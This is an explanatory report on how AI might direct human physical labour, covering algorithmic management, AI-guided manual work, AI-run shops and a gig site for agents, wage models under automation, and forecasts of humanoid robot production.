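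Doubling the manual workforce would require most office workers to change jobs. Anthropic estimates that physical tasks fill 46% of American working hours, so about 85% of the remaining hours would have to shift to physical tasks. In a country where three-quarters of working hours are already physical, shifting all the rest would add only a third. Some office workers would retire or live on savings instead of taking manual jobs.

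### Would machines and materials limit the gain?

Better direction doesn't help while a worker is waiting for a machine. The cutting machine at Gent, the small Cleveland manufacturer, takes 7 seconds per part however well an AI directs its operator. If machines set the pace for 60% of the time a job takes, doubling the worker's speed during the other 40% raises output by only 25%.

More workers can increase the output of the same machines by running extra shifts. A workshop that opens for eight hours a day could triple its hours, but steelworks and chip plants already run around the clock. Binder expects idle factories to increase production early in an AI-driven investment boom, and thinks more people may work in factories while the boom lasts. But he estimates that even with AGI, electricity generation would take about four years to double.

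Ten times the physical output would require far more electricity, steel and machinery than could be added within a few years, unless AI also greatly reduced waste. A twofold or threefold increase is easier to defend, and would still be extraordinary, because productivity growing at 2% a year takes 35 years to double.

### Software that assigns and times work

Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for software that assigns work, sets its pace or judges how well people do it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, describes warehouses and call centres as the places where such software monitors workers most intensely. Warehouse software regularly calculates workers' productivity rates and their pace in real time, and firms judge workers mainly against preset targets. The study also discusses a "lenient" version used elsewhere that neither targets individual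 productivity nor reports on workers as they work.

*AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) studied an app that suggests routes to taxi drivers where it predicts high demand. The app helped only the less-skilled drivers, and narrowed the productivity gap between them and skilled drivers by 14%.

The app cut the time drivers spent searching for customers by only about 5% on average, according to the University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025). That saves 12 minutes for a driver who spends half of an eight-hour shift searching. Many less-skilled drivers didn't use the app at all, the university reports, possibly because they were reluctant to try new technology.

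Ride-hailing shows a larger difference. Cramer and Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, compared Uber drivers with taxi drivers in several American cities. The share of working time spent with a passenger in the car was about 30% higher for Uber drivers, and the share of miles driven with a passenger was about 50% higher. Cramer and Krueger listed better matching software as one likely reason, along with Uber's size, its flexible prices and hours, and inefficient taxi regulations.

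UPS says the software that plans its drivers' stops saves about 100 million miles a year. That is about 7 miles per route each working day, across 55,000 routes. The drivers still park, carry the parcels and find the door.

Working at a pace set by software may also harm workers. A US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders reported in December 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also said that Amazon's internal studies had linked faster work to injuries. Amazon disputed the report. The comparison with the industry average doesn't isolate the effect of the software, because Amazon's warehouses also differ in their robots, shifts and hiring.

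*The New York Times* reported in 2021 that Amazon was losing about 3% of its hourly workers each week before the pandemic, or about 150% a year. At that rate, a warehouse with 1,000 workers would have to hire about 1,500 people a year to maintain its staff. Software that tells new workers exactly what to do makes such high turnover more affordable because they need little training, so firms may have less reason to make people want to stay.

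Workers don't necessarily share in the gains from better software. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers and found that average hourly pay fell after Uber began using software to vary fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical.

### AI guidance for hands-on jobs

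Some of the best evidence that AI can guide beginners through manual work comes from medicine. In a 2021 trial by Narang and colleagues in *JAMA Cardiology*, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned the hearts of 240 patients by following software instructions on how to move the probe. Cardiologists judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

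The ultrasound task suited AI guidance unusually well. Each movement of the probe changed the picture on the screen, so the software could immediately detect whether the nurse had moved it the right way. The work took little strength, the nurses already knew how to handle patients and had received brief training, and specialists interpreted the images. A plumber loosening a seized joint behind a wall, by contrast, gets most of the feedback by touch, which a camera can't pick up.

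Simpler instructions can also save time. In 2015, the logistics company DHL reported that picking became 25% more efficient in a Dutch warehouse when workers wore smart glasses that showed them where to go and how many items to take. The trial lasted three weeks and involved only ten workers, and much of the benefit probably came from no longer having to hold scanners and paper lists.

Anthropic's first trial with a robot dog, in August 2025, tested whether AI could supply technical know-how. Ilie and colleagues randomly divided eight Anthropic staff into two teams and gave only one team access to Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. The Claude team took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed.

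Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot dog and its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect information online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint. The researchers expected no benefit from Claude when people steered the dog with the manufacturer's controller, and the team with Claude didn't use it for that. The trial had only two teams working for one day, so it can't show precisely how much AI helps. The participants were also unusually familiar with Claude.

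Ten months later, a newer Claude model could do most of these tasks alone, so people may do this kind of technical work with AI guidance only briefly before AI can do it without them. Repairs that require hands can remain work that people do with AI guidance for longer.

### Shops run by AI agents

AI agents have begun to make the decisions in a few small businesses while people do the physical work. In one of these, Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup that worked on the project, went on to run several more shops. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines with just over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 per machine.

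In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also made mistakes in their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

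Luna also had trouble enforcing its own rules. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). After repeated warnings, Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). With a better memory, Luna might have dealt with the problem much earlier. The human review is probably worth keeping, since an agent that forgets its own policies could also forget a worker's excuse.

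The shop doesn't appear to earn enough to pay its staff. At $26 an hour, two full-time workers would cost $104,000 a year, more than the shop's starting budget. In September, a reporter from the news site SFGATE found no customers there, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, sends staff instructions on Slack. Futurism, citing the Associated Press, reports that the café had at one point taken in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. In November, it still had fewer than ten purchases on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

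Mona made several mistakes because it didn't understand the physical place it was managing. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

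Many new cafés lose money under human managers too, so the losses are weaker evidence of how well AI can direct baristas than the mistakes are. Mona could leave the coffee-making to skilled baristas, and it also relied on them to know what was in the kitchen. Cameras and an accurate inventory would prevent some of these errors. One barista told the Associated Press that managers had more reason than workers to worry about their jobs, but for now the café's staff do part of the manager's work.

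### Do agents really hire people for errands?

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people to do physical tasks. It attracted a lot of publicity and soon reported 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded its public listings about two weeks after launch and found far less activity, though a single listing can offer places to many workers.

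| On RentAHuman, 20 February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, as reported by the site | 539,000 |
| Task listings | 303 |
| Places for workers in those listings | 12,049 |
| Applications | 50,953 |
| Places filled | About 295 |
| Listings marked "completed" | 37 |
| Completed listings that recorded a filled place | 2 |

Workers submitted about 170 applications for every place filled. Nine listings, which mostly sought social media engagement such as likes and follows, accounted for two-thirds of the filled places. Remote workers could do 92% of the listed tasks, so very little of the demand was for physical work.

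Agents may not have posted most of the tasks either. Only a third of the listings came through the channels meant for software, and Mehta and Deshkumar caution that people can use those channels too. Some agents may also have used the ordinary website, which would make their share higher. The median payment was $25 per worker, but in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing.

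The site may have become busier since then. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but profiles are a poor measure of demand because signing up takes workers little effort or money. The home page doesn't show how many tasks people have completed or been paid for. The company has a team of three, and its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator mentions collecting data for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

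### Which skills can instructions replace?

AI instructions can replace much of what a worker has to know, but far less of what a worker's body has to do.

| What the job requires | Can AI instructions supply it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the procedure | Mostly | Which valve to close before removing a pump |
| Diagnosis | Often, if the worker can show or measure the fault | Why a boiler keeps shutting down |
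| Planning | Mostly | Which parts to bring, and which job to do first |
| Practised hands | No, though coaching can speed up practice | Laying an even weld |
| Touch | Only where a tool can measure it | Noticing that a bolt is going in crooked |
| Strength and stamina | No, though hoists and other machines help | Carrying plasterboard upstairs |

Instructions can't replace practice, partly because they come too slowly. A spoken correction takes a second or more, while a welder adjusts the torch continuously as the metal melts. A beginner may understand exactly what to do and still be unable to do it. Better tools can reduce the need for some of this skill. For instance, a torque wrench lets a beginner tighten a bolt correctly without learning how tight it should feel.

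In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that AI will change the value of human expertise instead of simply eliminating jobs. For example, a taxi app replaced some of the skill of knowing where to find customers, but everyone using it still had to be able to drive.

How much AI could shorten training depends on how much of a job is know-how. Suppose a trade takes 4,000 hours to learn, half of them spent on what to do and half on practising the movements. If AI instructions made 80% of the know-how training unnecessary, the total would fall to 2,400 hours. If know-how took 90% of the training instead of half, the total would fall to 1,120 hours. People could also start earning sooner by doing the simpler tasks under AI guidance while they practised the harder ones.

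More people could then do the work, including those who had never had the chance to train or who needed instructions in another language. Experienced workers would lose some of their advantage over beginners, especially if they knew a lot but could no longer lift heavy loads. Reliability would matter more. Andon Market dismissed a worker for being late, a problem that Luna's instructions had not fixed.

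Expertise also protects workers from bad instructions. The baristas in Stockholm knew what would happen to an egg in a high-speed oven, but a beginner following an AI's directions inside an electrical panel might not recognise a dangerous mistake. Licensing rules would stop many beginners from doing such work alone anyway. So an employer might use AI-guided beginners for most of a job but keep an electrician on site to check the wiring before anyone turns on the power.

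## What happens to pay for physical work when AI does the thinking?

Pay for physical work could rise or fall. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI would compete for physical work and push pay down, but cheap AI thinking would push it up because output would increasingly depend on how much physical work people could do. If many office workers lost their jobs at once, pay could fall sharply for some years. Slower change and heavy investment would make a rise more likely, but pay couldn't go far above the cost of a robot that does the same work.

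### More workers, but more valuable work

Suppose an economy's output depends on the amount of cognitive work, C, and physical work, P:

output = 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/P)

The formula makes it hard to replace either kind of work with the other. With 100 units of each, output is 100. Ten times as much cognitive work, with the same physical work, raises output only to 182. In a competitive market, physical workers earn what one more unit of their work adds to output:

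physical wage = 2 × (C ÷ (C + P))²

At the start, 60 people do cognitive work and 40 do physical work, one unit each. AI then takes over all the cognitive work.

| Situation | C | P | Physical wage | Output | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 0.72 | 48 | 100% |
| AI doubles cognitive work, and office workers stop working | 120 | 40 | 1.13 | 60 | 75% |
| AI only replaces the office workers, who all move to physical work | 60 | 100 | 0.28 | 75 | 38% |
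| AI doubles cognitive work, and office workers all move | 120 | 100 | 0.60 | 109 | 55% |
| AI supplies 1,000 units, and office workers all move | 1,000 | 100 | 1.65 | 182 | 91% |

If all the office workers move to physical work, AI has to supply 150 units of cognitive work, two and a half times what those workers used to do, before the physical wage returns to 0.72. With 120 units from AI, the physical wage would fall to 0.60 if they all moved, but rise to 0.80 if half of them retired instead.

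The wage also depends on when people change jobs. If AI doubled cognitive work before anyone moved, the wage would rise from 0.72 to 1.13, then fall to 0.60 as people changed jobs, and rise again as AI expanded. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, also separate intelligence from physical production, and they stress that AI can grow much faster than machinery or the workforce. According to Stull (2025), in *How might AI shape the future of work?*, people in Kording and Marinescu's model shift toward physical jobs, and wages may rise at first and fall later.

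The example's starting wages are unrealistic, because office workers earn only 0.32, less than half as much as physical workers. Moving to physical work at 0.60 nearly doubles their pay. In reality, many office workers earn more than warehouse workers, so the move would cut their pay. The example is still useful for showing which way physical pay moves.

The physical wage also plateaus, never exceeding 2 however much thinking AI supplies, because output can't grow without more physical work. Kording and Marinescu find a similar plateau when intelligence and physical work are hard to substitute for each other. If output could come entirely from either one, wages in their model would keep growing. Kording told Penn Today that the two are not very substitutable, because "we kind of need actual stuff".

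### Robots limit how far pay can rise

An employer won't normally pay a person more than a robot costs for the same work. Suppose the starting wage of 0.72 represents the $26 an hour that an American warehouse worker costs. With 1,000 units of AI thinking, the worker's cost would rise to about $60. If robots could do an hour of the worker's job for $40, firms would start buying them once AI supplied about 290 units, and pay would stop rising at $40.

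The ceiling affects workers' share of output much more than their pay. If AI supplied 1,000 units and firms could get as many robots as they wanted at that price, robots would do about 244 units of physical work alongside people's 100. Output would be 512, compared with 182 without robots. Workers would still earn 54% more than at the start, but their share of output would be 22% instead of 91%.

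As robots get cheaper, the ceiling on pay falls. If robot costs fell 3% a year, a $40 ceiling would take 14 years to reach today's $26. At 15% a year, it would take less than three. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a preliminary estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' on the same tasks.

Higher wages also speed up the arrival of robots. If pay rose from $26 to $60, robots would become as competitive with workers as if the cost of robots had fallen by 56%. That is most of the 70% fall that Anthropic estimates would make robots competitive for 10% of working hours. The actual effect would be somewhat smaller because the people who look after robots would also earn more.

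Low wages, by contrast, discourage automation. The robot in the earlier cost example did an hour's worth of human work for $23, a little less than a warehouse worker costs. If displaced office workers pushed the worker's cost down to $21.50, as in the case where AI doubles cognitive work, the robot would no longer be worth buying, because paying its attendants less would reduce its cost only to about $22. An influx of new workers could therefore keep warehouse work human for longer but make it worse paid.

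Pay can be far below its ceiling. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that even after AI can do everything, some work stays human because so many people are available to do it that their pay is too low to justify using machines.

The ceiling on pay also differs between jobs. For packers, it is already close to their current pay. Electricians have no direct ceiling because robots can't do their job, although customers could still avoid some of the cost by choosing equipment that needs less wiring. Home care aides could earn more than an equally capable robot costs if families or regulators insisted on a person.

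### Why a sudden change could be worse than a slow one

The example assumes that the 60 office workers can start physical work immediately, but real workers need vans, tools and workplaces. Suppose tools account for 30% of physical production in a standard formula, and the 100 workers have to share the tools that the original 40 used. With 1,000 units of AI thinking, the physical wage would then rise by 82% instead of 130%.

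Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages as the result of a race between automation and investment. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, machines can do more of the tasks over time. Automation raises wages at first because the economy can use its plentiful machines for more of the work, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. Past a certain point, labour is no longer scarce and a worker earns only as much as a machine.

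The point at which labour stops being scarce depends on how many machines the economy has. If machines can supply as much work as people, that point comes when half of all tasks can be automated. If they can supply ten times as much, it comes at 91%. In one such example, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%.

Korinek and Suh's simulations can give a rough idea of how wages would change if AI took over office work overnight. In the simulations, machines do 61% of tasks at the start, and workers receive 66% of output. Anthropic estimates that about 54% of American working hours are not physical. If AI took over all that work and nobody built any new machines, wages in the model would fall by almost two-thirds. The stock of machines would have to nearly double before wages recovered.

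The predicted fall is probably too large, because the model assumes that thinking takes as much machinery as physical work. If AI needs little capital to do office work, more is left for the tools and buildings that physical workers use. If data centres absorb most investment, the model's prediction is more relevant.

Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks, which fits a world where AI can do office work before robots can do repairs. Wages collapse at first and start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. That timing depends on assumed rates of saving and automation, so it isn't a forecast.

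Gradual automation is much better for workers in this model. With the values used in the model's simulations, faster automation increases long-run wage growth until machines are taking over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If they take over more than 18% a year, wages stop growing. Robots have learned to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year, according to Anthropic, so steady progress at that pace would raise wages, but a burst of AI progress in office work is more dangerous for pay.

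Korinek and Suh find that if machines eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save and invest. In their scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In their five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years.

Scarce land or minerals can have a similar effect more slowly. When Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource a 10% weight in production, wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always remain for people.

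### Will people always have a bottleneck to fill?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones show how workers could keep most of a growing economy's income while doing an ever smaller share of its tasks. They compare production to a chain only as strong as its weakest links. Goods made by machines become cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever still requires human work.

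The worked example has the same pattern. When AI supplies 1,000 units of thinking, the economy uses ten times as much cognitive work as physical work but spends only 9% of its income on cognitive work. A simulation by Aghion and colleagues automates a constant fraction of the economy's remaining tasks each year. Machines' share of income rises to about a third and stays there, leaving about two-thirds for workers even as automation approaches 100%. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on the pace of automation, which they had too little evidence to predict.

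Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the biggest economic gains from AI have to wait until machines have replaced the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. On this view, physical work that machines can't yet do could stay valuable because it limits output, which is also why AI's benefits are slow to arrive.

Restrepo reaches a much less favourable conclusion about workers' share of income because he assumes machines can eventually do all of this work. He calls a task a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods, much of which is physical. In his model, growing computing power eventually automates every bottleneck. Pay settles at or below the cost of the computing, energy and machinery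 needed to copy a person's work. As the economy grows, workers' share of income approaches zero.

Aghion and colleagues' simulation is built on the assumption that people will always have some essential work to do, while Restrepo's is built on the assumption that they will eventually have none. The evidence on robots fits the first assumption for now, since 26% of physical work can't be done by robots anywhere, but it gives little reason to think this will always be true.

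*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that physical tasks are much harder to automate than cognitive ones. In the model, workers keep a fixed share of income if machines can never do some essential physical work. In a numerical example where machines eventually can do all of it, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and workers' share of income falls to half. The share falls to zero after about 92 years, when machines take over physical work too.

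Bara's estimate of 92 years for physical automation is a weak guide to timing. It assumes that computing power grows about 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, the estimate would fall to about 27 years. Bara also measures the difficulty of physical work only in computing power, but a plumbing robot also needs durable hands and access to the pipe.

His formula also lets people substitute more easily between physical and cognitive work than the worked example does, so the physical wage never levels off. If all 100 people did physical work and AI supplied 10,000 units of thinking, the wage would be about eight times its starting level, compared with 2.7 times in the worked example. Wage predictions can therefore depend as much on assumptions about substitution as on assumptions about AI.

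### Would workers as a group gain?

Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher after full automation than in an economy with no AI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a separate zone without AI and produce as much as before, so a competitive economy would keep them out of that zone only if they produced at least as much in the wider economy. In the worked example, total pay also rises, from 48 to about 60, even when AI supplies only 120 units and the physical wage falls.

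Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident. They point out that workers today are moving from partial to full automation, and that Restrepo's comparison with an economy without AI doesn't establish that this move would help them. Workers in a separate zone would also need land, energy and minerals. Restrepo accepts that his argument is weaker if these are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with AI firms for them. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI firms could use their wealth to gain political power and pay workers less than the model predicts.

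Even if total pay rose, pay in some occupations could still fall. Restrepo describes two ways pay could adjust. If AI can do a job but computing power is scarce, automation is gradual and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful and the technology suddenly improves, pay can drop overnight. The same could happen with robots. If a million robots were already working in warehouses and a software update enabled them to hang drywall, drywall installers would have little warning.

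Until that happened, the installers might earn unusually high wages because nobody could automate their part of a building project. Restrepo expects such premiums to be large but temporary. A worker who spends years training for such a job would be taking a considerable risk, because the premium might not last long.

### When machines take over the skilled part of a job

Pay also depends on what AI leaves for people to do. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. It compared old and new descriptions of each job's tasks, and took rarer, more specialised words as a sign that a task needed more expertise. When machines removed a job's easier tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, because fewer people could do what remained. Removing the harder tasks tended to have the opposite effect, because more people could then do the job.

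Computers took over routine tasks from bookkeepers and stock clerks, leaving bookkeepers with more problem-solving and stock clerks with more counting, stocking and weighing. The table shows pay adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
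| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Stock clerks are a close precedent for AI-directed labour, because software took over much of the thinking and left people with the physical part. Over 38 years, their employment almost tripled while their real pay fell by 13%. Other changes in that period, such as the growth of large retailers and warehouses, probably affected both numbers. But the same pattern appears across many occupations, so stock clerks are unlikely to be a special case.

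AI could lower pay for repair jobs in which diagnosis is the scarce skill. A plasterer's pay might rise if AI took over quotes and scheduling, leaving more time for skilled handwork. Autor and Thompson found that employment tended to fall in occupations that lost tasks, regardless of how skilled those tasks were, so cheaper diagnosis wouldn't necessarily create more repair jobs.

Workers can also earn more without becoming more skilled if they work with people or machines that are good at something else. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models how skills combine within a firm, using the same kind of formula as the worked example. In the paper's illustration, six coders earn 1.49 each when they work only with one another and 4.13 each when six writers join them.

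An AI that plans well could raise a builder's pay, because firms can copy the AI but not the builder, so the builder's work would be scarcer. However, Imas and colleagues find that firms' decisions about their size and staffing can reverse this effect. A construction company that used AI to redesign its buildings for factory assembly might need far fewer builders.

### What factory robots did to pay

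Industrial robots have modestly reduced wages in the places that used them most. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Someone earning $26 an hour would lose about 11 cents an hour.

The number of industrial robots rose by roughly one per thousand workers over that period, so the national effect was small. If the effect grew in proportion, cutting wages by 10% would take about 24 robots per thousand workers. That extrapolation is very uncertain, because those robots mostly did factory jobs. General-purpose robots would compete with people in many more places, but might also reduce the cost of building homes and caring for patients.

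Evidence from other countries is more favourable. Graetz and Michaels studied 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although less-skilled workers' share of employment fell. Local and national studies can reach different answers because workers near an automated factory can lose while customers elsewhere gain from cheaper goods.

Kausik (2026) is more optimistic about average pay. He estimates that workers in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries receive a larger share of output than would maximise their wages, so further automation would raise wages while reducing that share. He also estimates that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Warehouse workers could still be worse off even if average pay rose. The 16% estimate also comes from a period when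 office work was growing and could absorb people who left factories, which it could not do if AI did the office work.

### Are office workers moving into physical jobs?

Determining whether displaced office workers are affecting physical jobs requires data on both employment and pay. If these workers were the main influence, employment in physical jobs would rise while pay fell or grew more slowly than elsewhere. If AI were mainly making physical work more valuable, employment and pay would both rise.

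Early evidence that people are losing office opportunities is clearer than evidence of where they go next. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. Young people's employment as health aides grew over the same period. This fits a shift toward physical work, but the aides weren't necessarily people who would otherwise have worked in offices.

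Interest in practical training has also grown. The National Student Clearinghouse reported that enrolment at American community colleges with a strong vocational focus rose by about 12% in the year to spring 2025. Colleges were still recovering from the pandemic, so AI may explain only part of the increase.

Workers displaced by AI could enter some physical jobs much sooner than others. Warehouses often train new workers in days, and federal rules require at least 75 hours of training for home health aides at agencies paid by Medicare. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Warehouse and care workers would therefore face extra competition first, and both groups already earn less than most tradespeople.

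If one in ten full-time-equivalent workers in America's non-physical jobs looked for physical work instead, there would be about 8.6 million of them, roughly twice the number of home health and personal care aides in the country. Spread across all physical work, they would increase its workforce by about 12%, but most could not become electricians or nurses without years of training.

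## How quickly could enough robots be built?

Robots may become cheaper than workers years before manufacturers have made enough of them to change who does the work. Humanoid makers are on course to ship about 54,000 robots in 2026, mostly for shows, research and data collection. If output doubles every year, the total built will pass 16 million in 2034 and 100 million in 2036. A surge in demand could bring those dates forward by a few years. A fully automated economy might double its number of robots about once a year, but reaching that point would take several years.

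### Robots made so far

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Industrial arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
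| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

At that pace, manufacturers would make about 620,000 industrial arms in 2026, more than ten for every humanoid. Arms will probably do most of the new robot work in factories for some years, but their output is growing far too slowly to transform the economy.

Nobody has an exact count of humanoids. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives figures of 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global, over 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, whose figure covers only Chinese makers. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

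The most recent total comes from Counterpoint Research, which counted over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 16,000 that Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives for 2025.

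Few of these robots do factory or warehouse work. In the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Manufacturing and logistics received 13% and 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that another 19% guided visitors or helped shoppers. IDC (2026) similarly puts over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Smart Analytics Global instead puts industrial and commercial use above 70%, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The firms may differ in how they classify robots hired out for shows.

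### Capacity and plans

A factory's capacity is the number of robots it could make in a year, which can be far more than it sells. The 2026 shipments below come from 杨, and the 2025 shipments come from Omdia figures in Fortune (2026). Denain and Rivière estimated Agility's output, and the last column gives the companies' own statements.

| Maker | Robots shipped or made | Stated capacity or plan |
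|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | About 9,700 in the first half of 2026 | – |
| Unitree | Over 7,000 in the first half of 2026 | Plan to ship 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026 |
| UBTECH | About 1,000 in the first half of 2026 | Plan to ship 5,000 of its Walker S robots in 2026 |
| Figure | A few hundred at most in 2025 | Capacity of up to 12,000 a year on its first line |
| Tesla | A few hundred at most in 2025 | Plan for a line making 1 million a year |
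| Agility | 150 to 500 a year | Plan for capacity of 10,000 a year |
| 1X | – | Plan to supply up to 10,000 to companies owned by the investor EQT by 2030 |

UBTECH raised its plan to 5,000 robots, up from 2,000 to 3,000. To meet it, the company would have to deliver about four times as many robots in the second half of the year as in the first. Figure announced its capacity in March 2025 and shipped at most a few hundred robots that year, so the size of its production line did not limit its shipments.

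China's programme to deploy humanoids at the 10,000-unit scale by the end of 2026 is small next to these totals, since AgiBot alone shipped almost that many in six months. The target is harder to meet if only robots working in factories and warehouses count. If their share stays at the first half's 18%, about 9,700 of the year's 54,000 humanoids would go to factories and warehouses.

### How long until there are 100 million?

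If yearly output grows by a constant factor g, the total number of robots made after n years is:

total = first year's output × (gⁿ − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

If robot output starts at 20,000 a year and doubles every year, the total reaches 100 million in about 12 years. If output triples every year, it takes a little over 8. Starting from 54,000 a year, the times are about 11 years with doubling and 7.5 with tripling. Nearly tripling the starting figure shortens the time by less than a year and a half, so disagreements over the current count hardly matter compared with the growth rate.

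The robot in the earlier cost example did about as much work as one full-time employee, running 5,000 hours a year at 40% of human speed. At that rate, 16 million robots could do 10% of America's work. Anthropic expects robots to become competitive for that share once costs have fallen about 70%. The table gives the year the world's total number of robots would pass each milestone.

| Growth in yearly output | 16 million, from 54,000 in 2026 | 100 million, from 54,000 in 2026 | 100 million, from 9,700 in 2026 |
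|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 2038 | 2042 | 2047 |
| Doubles yearly | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |
| Triples yearly | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 |

The last column counts only robots for factories and warehouses. Even if robots became cheap enough tomorrow to do a tenth of American work, manufacturers doubling their output each year would need until 2034 to make enough of them, and other countries would also want robots.

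Wear reduces the number of robots in use, but not by much when production is growing rapidly. If output doubles yearly and each robot lasts five years, 97% of all the robots ever made are still working. If each lasts two years, 75% are.

Production of humanoid robots more than tripled in 2026, but it started from a tiny base, and most buyers didn't need the robots to do useful work. Denain and Rivière call that growth "probably anomalous" and consider four-legged robots a better guide to future growth. If production doubled every year to reach a total of 100 million humanoids by 2036, manufacturers would have to make about 55 million in that year, more than half the number of cars and trucks the world now makes annually. They would have little reason to build that many factories unless the robots could do a wide range of paid work.

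### If demand suddenly surged

Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if robots became able to do most manual tasks by the end of 2027. They looked at wars that made governments suddenly want far more of a complicated product. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before demand jumped in the Second World War, and 2.8-fold a year afterward. Synthetic rubber output went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, though the industry took four years to build. In the closest comparisons, the yearly growth factor after the jump in demand was 1.4 to 2.2 times what it had been before.

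They assumed that humanoid output would be about 200,000 a year when demand surged. Output would reach roughly that level if it doubled every ten months from the third quarter of 2026. Growth at wartime rates from that point would raise it to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

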